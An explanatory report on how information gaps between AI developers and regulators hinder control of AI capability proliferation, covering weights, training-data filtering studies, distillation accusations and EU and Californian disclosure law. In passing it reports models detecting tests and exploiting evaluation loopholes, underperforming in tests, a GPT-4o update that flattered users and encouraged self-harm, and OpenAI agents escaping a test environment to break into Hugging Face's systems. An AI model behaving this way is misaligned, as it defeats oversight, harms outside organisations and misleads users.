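# Information asymmetry between AI developers and outsiders as an obstacle to controlling the spread of AI capabilities

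## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision has relevant facts that the other lacks and cannot easily check. In artificial intelligence, the better-informed party is usually the developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek that trains large models and sells access to them or gives them away. The developer knows what text went into a model, how the training ran, what went wrong, and how the model scored on unpublished tests. Almost everyone else sees only the finished product and what the company chooses to write about it.

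Outsiders have different reasons for wanting the information they lack. Regulators have to decide whether a model needs restrictions. Independent evaluators in government institutes and private research groups try to measure what it can do. Rival firms want to match it. Other states want to know whether a competitor has built something that threatens them, and some want to obtain the model themselves. The public is affected by how the model is used but usually learns the least about it.

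The information gap becomes a security problem because AI capabilities can spread to people or states that did not have them, a process called capability proliferation. A government that wants to keep help with biological weapons out of the wrong hands must first find out which models can give such help, who holds them and whether anyone has copied them. Kembery argued in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) that regulators had grown used to powerful models that needed enormous, easily tracked data centres, and that smaller, cheaper and downloadable models would be much harder for them to detect.

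### The International AI Safety Report's account

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, notes that developers know which data they used, which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal evaluations. They keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property, although several jurisdictions have begun to require some disclosure.

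High development costs make the secrecy harder to overcome. In most sciences, another laboratory can repeat a doubtful experiment, but hardly anyone outside the AI industry can afford to check a developer's claim by rebuilding the model. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also run internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer to the public, so an outside tester may be examining a model that its maker has already surpassed.

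Bengio and colleagues distinguish this information gap from developers' incomplete understanding of their own models. Developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge in training, they often cannot explain a particular output, and a model may perform worse in a test than it would elsewhere. Even if developers disclosed everything, regulators would therefore share their uncertainty. Still, policymakers must choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting while the risk grows, and the facts developers already have would help considerably with that choice.

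### Weights, code and training data

Most of what a developer could show an examiner is the model's weights, the code that produced it and the data it learned from. Showing this material is risky because it can also help someone copy the model. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping them secure.

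Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and the code to run them has the model. They are the most direct evidence an examiner can have. Examiners with the weights can run their own tests, and they can also train the model a little further (a step called fine-tuning) so that it no longer refuses requests, then test what it can do. They cannot read the model's abilities off the weights, because the information is spread across billions of numbers in ways that nobody can yet reliably trace.

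A recipient with worse intentions can do the same things, and can do them indefinitely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, then went back to the old version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b because it is an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. People download it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot change or delete their copies.

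Code, in the broad sense, covers the training software, its settings and the methods that engineers have worked out by trial and error. An examiner could use it to learn how much computing the training used, what behaviour the developer rewarded, and whether a safeguard is part of the model or a separate filter that a user could switch off. Someone with a copy of the code would still need data and a great many chips to reproduce the model's abilities, but the copy would lower the cost of doing so. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months as methods improve, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 13 months. A rival that obtained a leaked method could gain several months of that progress at once.

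Open-weight releases seldom include this material. Meta published the weights of its Llama models and the code to run them, but not the code to train them. Bengio and colleagues note that most releases also leave out the training data. Outsiders can therefore have the whole model without knowing how it was trained.

Training data is the text, images or other records from which a model learns. A copy of the data gives a recipient only part of what they need to build a model, which also takes code and computing power. The data's value to an examiner is clearest in experiments where researchers removed some of it.

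### What the filtering experiments show

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They trained some models on the full dataset. For the others, they compiled a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 percent of the main training set. A milder version passed some of them to a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

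The filtered models scored poorly on questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with conventional safeguards resisted. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

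Two models may both decline to answer a question about a pathogen, one because its developer trained it to refuse and the other because it never learned the answer. An examiner who can only chat with them will struggle to tell which is which, yet the first is far easier to misuse if its weights get out. An accurate record of the training data would make it much easier to tell them apart.

Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the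 compute. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

Filtering a model's training data may not keep it ignorant for long. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, at least at the two largest sizes. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, or less than a day on a single high-end chip, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for under $100.

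Those sums assume that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it, which will not always be true. Even so, a safeguard that withstands 300 million tokens of further training is strong compared with others, yet training on that many tokens costs very little. An examiner can use a data record to learn what a model lacked when its developer finished it, but the record is much less useful for judging what someone could add within a week. A small collection of the removed material may be all that a copier still needs.

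A list of the training data also doesn't show how durable a safeguard is. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and, between normal training steps, pushed the model to get worse at medicine. Bringing a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it would have taken after filtering alone. Two developers could therefore truthfully show the same filtered dataset and have models that differ greatly in how easily an attacker can retrain them, and an examiner would have to look at the training code to find out.

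Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at data filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They say it is difficult to compare this attempt with more successful ones because model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, often leave out how much data the developer filtered.

### Four routes of spread

Release is the most visible way AI capabilities spread, because the developer makes the weights public. The model's later spread is harder to track, since users modify it and pass it on, often across borders. People have fine-tuned thousands of the open-weight text models now in circulation to disable their safeguards.

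Theft gives the thief a closed model, which is on average more capable than any model available for download. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice the theft, and one that does has little reason to disclose it.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. The copier needs only enough access to ask the original model questions and collect its answers. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a November 2026 trade-press article from Tom's Hardware, reports that many in the industry believe Chinese developers have caught up largely through distillation, and that several of the leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Outsiders cannot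 easily judge who is right, because the best evidence would be the accused company's training data.

In independent development, a second group reaches the same ability on its own. Kembery quotes a projection that the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, even as the cost of the best models keeps rising. Nothing leaks from the original developer, which may know no more about the new model than a regulator does.

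### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a new capability stays with its developer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had found an average lag of four months on an index combining many benchmarks.

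In cybersecurity the lag appears to be longer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. A model half a year behind can still do harm. According to Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

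The lag may soon widen. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that Chinese models would trail by nine months if tighter export controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation take hold. All these figures give the lag behind closed models that outsiders have been able to test. The lag behind the systems that companies keep for internal use is presumably longer, and only the companies could say by how much.

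If the recent pattern holds, a regulator who learns of a dangerous new ability on the day a closed model is released has three to seven months before people can download a comparable model. Each of those months in which only the developer knows about the ability leaves the regulator with one month less.

### What developers do not know

Outside evaluators also have information that developers lack. They keep their test questions secret because a model trained on the questions can score well from memory, and Reuel and colleagues list the protection of evaluation data among the field's unsolved problems. The developer then has to accept a result without being able to check the quality of the test. In biology, the questions and source texts may themselves be sensitive. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, drew its list of terms from a collection of papers that is open only to researchers who apply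 for access.

Governments hold classified intelligence about who is trying to steal what. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies lack access to it, so a company may be guarding its weights against a foreign intelligence service that its own government knows far more about.

In a proper test of a closed model, therefore, both the developer and the evaluator have secrets to protect. The developer risks losing the model if it hands over the weights, and the evaluator risks spoiling the test if it hands over the questions. One proposed solution is a trusted shared environment, a physical or computational space where secret assets can be examined under rules both sides accept and only agreed results can leave.

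## What regulators need to know to limit the spread, and what they can demand

Before a developer and an authority set up a trusted shared environment, they have to agree on what the authority needs to find out there, which depends on the decision it faces. Five decisions matter most for limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities: whether a model has passed a danger threshold, whether its developer may publish the weights, whether someone has stolen the weights or the methods behind them, whether a large training run is under way, and whether a rival made its model by distillation. Developers hold most of the evidence on all five, and the law gives outsiders a right to only some of it.

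### Whether a model is dangerous

Many developers have written safety policies that promise stronger safeguards if a model passes a threshold of ability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, an authority needs to know how well the model performs dangerous tasks when skilled testers try hard to get the most out of it. The developer has those results, and it usually chose the threshold as well.

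Sometimes the developer doesn't have a clear answer either. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release. A score alone is therefore weak evidence, and the authority also needs to know which tasks the testers chose, what tools they gave the model and how long they kept trying.

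Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that European regulators are poorly placed to see these choices. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of large models, can demand documents, but the companies partly define the key terms of the rules it enforces. They decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when testing can stop, and no rule makes them disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal these choices without dictating them. This would make companies easier to compare, but outsiders would still have to take the reported results on trust.

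A regulator that wrongly judges a model harmless will let the developer sell it with weak safeguards and store its weights with ordinary security. The opposite mistake will delay a useful product. Companies complain loudly about delays, but a dangerous capability the regulator missed may go unnoticed until somebody uses it.

### Whether the developer may publish the weights

Publishing weights calls for more caution because the developer can't take them back. The authority needs to know what the model could do after a hostile user removed its refusals and trained it on whatever it lacked. The developer can find out by trying the same thing before release, and it knows what it filtered out of the training data. The authority then has to compare the result with the models that anyone can already download, and much of the evidence for that comparison is public.

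If the authority underestimates the model, a dangerous ability becomes permanently available. Overestimating the model deprives researchers and small firms of a useful tool, even though people who want to do harm already have something as good.

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would do little about copies that people have already downloaded. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission investigates, also allows an urgent order that keeps a model off the market early in a case. The Commission needs only an initial finding that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage. This power is more useful for an open-weight model, but the Commission can use it only if it learns enough about the model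 before the release date.

### Whether someone has stolen the model

To prove that model weights were stolen, an investigator needs records of who opened the weight files, which machines copied them and how much data left the company's network. The developer may have kept these records, and its cloud provider may have some of them. An intelligence service may also learn of the theft from the recipient's side. Stolen methods are harder to trace because an engineer who changes jobs can take a training technique along without copying any files.

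A government that does not know a model has been stolen will plan as if one company still controlled its capabilities. It may rely on export controls to keep a rival state behind when that state already has the model. Officials may also wrongly suspect theft when a foreign laboratory makes a sudden advance through its own engineering. They cannot tell the difference without the access records of the company whose model may have been stolen and the development records of the foreign laboratory.

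### Whether a large training run is under way

To prepare for a new model, a regulator has to know that someone is training it, roughly how much computing power the run uses and when it will finish. The developer knows all of this, and whoever operates the data centre knows part of it. Regulators use computing power as a warning sign because, as Kembery notes, it gives a rough indication, before a model is finished, of what the model will be able to do. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for possible large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

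Companies must also tell the European Commission about such models during development. The Commission says the duty begins when a company knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. This works for companies that intend to comply, but finding undeclared training runs requires other methods, such as monitoring chips and data centres.

The authority's mistake here is mainly that it learns of a model too late. If it first hears of the model at launch, it has no tests ready and no say in how the developer protects the weights. Officials can also raise a false alarm over a data centre that is only serving customers. A reporting threshold based on computing power will miss some dangerous models in any case. Extrapolating from falling costs, Kembery estimates that training a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 could cost about $83 by 2029. The figure is rough, but no plausible threshold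 would catch a training run that cheap.

### Whether a rival distilled the model

In a distillation dispute, each company holds part of the evidence. The company that owns the original model has logs of who queried the model and what it answered. The suspected copier has its training data, which would show whether it used those answers. An authority that sees only the logs can establish that someone collected many outputs, but not what that person did with them.

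A government that misjudges whether Chinese laboratories are catching up through their own research or by copying American models will put its effort into the wrong control. The developers of those models could slow copying by policing their accounts better, but restrictions on access will do little to slow laboratories that are catching up through their own research.

American developers have made such accusations since early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that January that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details. DeepSeek replied most clearly during peer review of its paper on R1. Its researchers told the referees that the model did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, *Nature* reported in September 2025. They acknowledged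 that they had trained the underlying model on web pages that contained some AI-generated text.

One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI. But other laboratories had tried to reproduce DeepSeek's method, and their results suggested to him that it probably worked well enough without copying. Outsiders could make this check because DeepSeek had published the method and the weights. The check could show that DeepSeek probably had no need to copy OpenAI, but not that it hadn't done so.

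The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 23 February. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its main model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts, and that one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned.

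| Company | Exchanges alleged | What the questions were after | Why Anthropic named this company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid politically censored topics | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request metadata that Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
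| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, signs in the infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent of the alleged exchanges, but 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could still be a useful addition to a training set. When DeepSeek released R1, it reported passing some of the model's reasoning ability to smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples. The post does not give the length of the exchanges or how many would have been useful for training.

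Anthropic's case against MiniMax is the strongest, because Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A switch on that scale across thousands of coordinated accounts looks much more like a single organisation collecting training material than ordinary customer behaviour, although an ordinary customer might also switch quickly.

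The whole accusation is true only if the accounts worked together, they belonged to the company named, that company trained on the answers, and the training accounts for a good part of what its models can now do. Anthropic's logs are direct evidence on whether the accounts were coordinated and reasonably good evidence on who owned them. Its evidence on training is indirect, mainly the kinds of question asked and the timing. On the last claim, Anthropic states that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it publishes no measurement.

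The post says that Anthropic is publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it contains mostly totals and conclusions. It includes one example prompt, which approximates the ones Anthropic saw, and no logs, account lists or network addresses. There are good reasons to hold these back. The logs could expose innocent customers, since the resellers mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests, and a full list of the warning signs would show the next copier what to hide. The mixing also makes the totals harder for outsiders to judge, because they can't see how Anthropic separated the two kinds of traffic.

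TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly to the allegations or answered press enquiries by the time it published. Their silence is weak evidence, particularly since an answer might have meant opening their training data. Several Chinese laboratories later issued denials, but these are also hard to check. Fortune (2026) said the companies were accused of violating corporate law, whereas Anthropic's own wording refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Distillation as such is legal, and Anthropic notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones.

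A few outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic says that in some cases other firms saw the same actors on their own platforms, and that it is sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Those firms can compare the indicators with their own logs, which would help confirm who ran the accounts. They cannot see what MiniMax or Moonshot trained on, though tests that look for traces of one model in another may eventually help.

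Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with all three companies and supports export controls on advanced chips. It argues that observers who do not know about distillation will see Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. That would be a serious error if Anthropic is right about how much distillation contributed. If it has overstated the contribution, policymakers could keep relying on controls that a rival has largely worked around through its own research. The public evidence does not settle which mistake is more likely.

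### What the law lets an authority see

Current laws require developers to disclose much more about training data than about weights and code, and most require a description of the data instead of the data itself. The table covers the main laws now in force in the European Union and California.

| Law | Applies from | Training data | Weights and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: companies' duties | 2 August 2025 | A summary for the public, with fuller documentation for the authorities on request | Documentation about the model |
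| EU AI Act: the Commission's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Further information on request | Access on request, for an evaluation |
| California's AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | A high-level summary for the public | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

The EU AI Act places duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the Act applies to providers who put models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Chinese and American companies that do so therefore have the same obligations as European ones.

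*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires each provider to keep technical documentation of its model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models must publish this summary too, but they do not have to keep the technical documentation if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

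Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition period, so a model's release date affects what the Commission can ask about it.

If documents are missing or unconvincing, *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation and anything else it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

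The stronger power is in *Article 92*, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information it requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks from one of the most advanced models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, or access to its source code.

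Article 92 does not name weights. The Commission filled that gap in July 2026 with the implementing regulation, which took effect on 10 August. It lists weights, source code and the model's hosting infrastructure among the things the Commission may ask to see. Examiners may also inspect and alter the state of the system while it runs, and they may get every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

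The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging of the examiners' activity, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. This stops the provider from collecting the test questions from its own logs.

The regulation's list does not include raw training data, but the list is open-ended and Article 91 allows requests for any information needed to assess compliance. The Commission could probably obtain samples of a dataset, or records of how the provider filtered it, if it explained why it needed them. It is less clear whether the Commission could demand a complete copy, and it would then have to store and search an enormous amount of material.

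### Confidentiality in European investigations

The Commission has a duty of confidentiality over everything it collects under Article 53, including trade secrets. Outside experts must accept the same duty and show that they have proper security procedures. To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission looks for shared ownership or staff, and for contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.

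Protecting confidential information is harder when the Commission prepares to fine a company, because the company then has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from its competitors. Under the implementing regulation, the accused company receives copies of the documents with the business secrets blacked out. A small number of named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the full documents, sometimes only at the Commission's premises, but may not pass the contents to the company. If one of them goes to work for the accused company or another firm in the same market within three years of the end of the investigation, they have to tell the Commission.

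The Commission can withhold even this access in exceptional cases, when the harm to the company that supplied a document would outweigh its value for the defence. But a competitor's advisers may still eventually read information that a developer volunteers, because the regulation treats voluntary supply as agreement to such access. A cautious developer might therefore reasonably prefer to let examiners look at its secrets on its own machines rather than send the Commission a copy.

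### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in dealings with the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

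The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that she wanted to know how they stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. She did not list distillation as a topic, though monitoring for misuse could capture some evidence of it.

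More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright because they had either failed to publish their training-data summary or ignored informal enquiries. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing the replies, some from Chinese firms, and had not named any of the companies. Virkkunen said that some developers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close contact with them, so the lack of a request does not show that the Commission trusts a company or has overlooked it.

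Accounts differ on how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". *Article 91* legally requires the provider to supply what the Commission asks for, but Euractiv explains that a company risks a fine for not replying only if it also ignores a second request. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover. A company that wanted to delay could probably gain some weeks, which matters when a rival's open-weight model may be only a few months behind.

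*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying a Euronews report, states that the AI Office sent the requests after the companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagreed on whether the AI Act covers such incidents. A developer under investigation may therefore be able to contest the Commission's right to request information before disclosing anything.

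The Commission also needs somewhere to test the models it gains access to. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and discussing them with Anthropic and OpenAI. The article did not specify which models the Commission would test there. The right to demand weights is of limited use until the Commission can store them as safely as the developer does, because a poorly protected copy in Brussels would give thieves another target.

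The European Commission still describes informal technical discussions with companies as its first choice for checking compliance. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes a secure tool through which people working with AI providers can report violations. This gives the Commission another way to get information that companies do not volunteer. A whistleblower can tell the Commission which document to ask for, which is often the hardest thing for an outsider to know.

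### What the public summaries reveal

Compliance with the European summary requirement began badly. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary using the official template. The paper also assessed five summaries from other developers, mostly small open-source teams, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. Small teams can write adequate summaries, so cost is not a convincing excuse for the largest companies. Enforcement had not yet begun in March, but in August Euractiv still described many summaries as sketchy or missing.

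California's AB 2013 similarly requires developers to post 12 kinds of information about the data behind generative AI systems available to the public, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

Two of the 12 items are relevant to proliferation. A developer has to disclose whether it cleaned or modified the data and for what purpose, which could reveal that it removed data on dangerous biology. It also has to disclose whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that another program generated, which includes the data produced by distillation. However, a developer that only used its own models to write practice questions would also answer yes, so the answer does little to identify a developer that copied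 someone else's model.

The law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define how detailed it must be. Developers consider their methods for selecting and cleaning data some of their most valuable know-how, and they say that detailed disclosure would help competitors imitate them. Without official guidance on what counts as a trade secret, developers have good reason to write in general terms. The law also exempts systems that companies develop for national security and supply only to the federal government, so it gives the public no information about some of the models that other states would most like to understand.

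xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block AB 2013, arguing among other things that it violates the company's right to free speech. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, report that a trial court refused to stop enforcement and that xAI has appealed. They support the law and compare its summary to the list of ingredients on a food label. They also stress how little it asks for: no source code, no weights and no trade secrets.

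The comparison with food labels works for a buyer who wants to know roughly what went into a product. An examiner judging whether someone could retrain a model for harm needs to know much more, such as which documents the developer filtered out and how well the filter worked. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) makes a related criticism of both the European and the Californian rules. It argues that a description of a dataset's contents leaves out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped it.

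### Incident reports and redactions in the United States

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models, deals with safety plans and accidents. It applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, as well as a report with each new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally. The summaries give the state some information about systems that no outsider can test, although the companies write the summaries themselves.

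A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's records law does not entitle the public to see the incident reports.

SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, normally within 15 days, but it defines the term narrowly. The definition centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that OpenAI had no duty to report when its autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, because nobody was hurt and the agents were taking part in a test. The one external investigation took place at OpenAI's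 offices on agreed terms, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account.

The definition of a critical safety incident is just as narrow on theft, covering unauthorised copying of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service took a complete copy of a leading model, this part of the law would not require the developer to tell California until somebody was injured or killed, and by then a warning would be less useful.

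New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Faster reports would help a regulator respond, but the developer still initially decides whether an event qualifies.

California's legislators have also considered who should audit AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. A register helps a company or an authority choose an honest auditor, but it does not settle what the auditor may examine, and Goyal and colleagues say auditors and companies remain deadlocked on that question.

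### Voluntary disclosure

The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press reported that the signatories had agreed to police themselves. No court can enforce the accord, and it gives no federal agency the right to inspect weights, code or data. If an auditor finds something alarming, the company decides what to tell the government.

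The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough measure of how much companies disclose voluntarily. A Stanford-led team scores each developer on 100 indicators, giving one point for each that the developer's disclosures satisfy. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

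Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers revised the indicators for 2025 and added several companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Comparing scores within 2025 is more informative. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing used for training, and what happens once people start using the model. The first two are among the facts that matter most for tracking the spread, because regulators need the training data to investigate distillation and the computing figures to notice a large training run.

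## Why developers withhold information, and what publication would cost

AI companies disclose little about their training data and computing, even though a well-known argument in economics implies that sellers will disclose what they know about their products without a law requiring it. By that argument, companies with safe models would publish the evidence, and everyone could assume the worst about the rest. Some of the argument's assumptions must therefore fail for AI companies.

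### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples, and Paul Milgrom published a version of it in the same year. A buyer knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie about it. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Every seller with any apples, even a monopolist, therefore does best by stating the full number. Economists call this unravelling because sellers disclose step by step. Those with the fullest boxes disclose first, which lowers the average number of apples in the boxes still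 unlabelled and gives the next seller a reason to disclose.

If the argument holds for AI, a developer whose model gave no help with biological weapons in tests would publish that result. Regulators could then treat a developer that published no result as if its model had given such help.

The prediction depends on buyers being able to check what the seller tells them. In two of Grossman's examples, anyone with a scale can check the weight of a diamond, but nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A developer's statement that its model gives novices no meaningful help with a weapon is closer to the doctor's claim. A careless company can publish the same statement as a careful one, so the careful company gains little by publishing it.

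Grossman's solution for quality that buyers cannot check is a warranty. A carmaker that promises to pay for breakdowns will lose money if its cars are bad, so the promise is evidence that they are good. An AI developer could similarly accept liability for harm, but a warranty works best when the failure is easy to see and the buyer suffers the harm. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that unsafe products also hurt people who never bought them, and that companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm. The victim of an attack planned with a stolen model would be one of these people, and could rarely prove which model the attacker used.

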